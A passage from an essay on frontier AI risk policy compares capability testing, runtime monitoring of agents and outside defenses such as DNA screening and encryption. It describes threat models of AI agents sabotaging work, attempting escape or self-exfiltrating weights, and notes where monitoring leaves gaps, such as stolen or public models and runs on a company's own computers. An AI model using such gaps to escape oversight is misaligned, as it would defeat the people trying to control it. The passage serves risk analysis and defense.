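OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's precautions by stage, from containing models during research to preventing misuse after release. Any company or government with a limited budget still has to decide where to spend the next dollar.

Capability tests should come first where they can detect an ability reliably. They can be run before anybody has used a model, and for a pathway with one exposure, there may be no later chance to stop the AI's contribution. One result can also guide decisions about security, access and release, as it did for Astra.

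But a model may pass a test only because the testers failed to bring out the ability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Companies can act on this doubt, as OpenAI did, but if they can't rule out danger for any new model, the test no longer helps them tell which models are dangerous. Companies also have a strong interest in the results of their own tests. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* noted that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can review this ability.

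Monitoring agents while they run doesn't require predicting every ability in advance. An agent that uses an unexpected method to reach a forbidden computer may still leave a record of doing so. Long operations leave many such records, and staff can use the same logs to detect sabotage, an attempted escape or an accident. For these pathways, extending coverage to unmonitored runs and making sure staff can stop them quickly is probably a better use of effort than making a detector slightly more sensitive.

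A company can monitor only the agents it runs, not a stolen model or one that anyone can download. And a conversation that looks honest may already have delivered a dangerous idea. Early detection on the company's own computers is still very valuable against self-exfiltration, which has to begin there, but it doesn't help with a model whose weights are already public.

Defenses outside the model protect against all of these systems. A DNA supplier can screen orders without knowing which AI a customer used, and a bank that has replaced its encryption is safer from a hostile government as well as from a careless AI company. They also work when testing has missed a dangerous capability. For threats from broken encryption and known pathogens, more new effort should go to these defenses than to better scanning of conversations.

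These defenses have to be in place before the threat appears, and each one has to be built separately. Screening DNA, for example, can help against a pathogen but not against a runaway model. Some pathways also offer outsiders almost nothing to watch. If a company's AI found a fundamentally better learning algorithm, the discovery and the first training run could both happen on the company's own computers, where no supplier, bank or cloud provider would be in a position to notice. The only warning would then come from tests and internal logs, and outsiders would depend on the company to share it.
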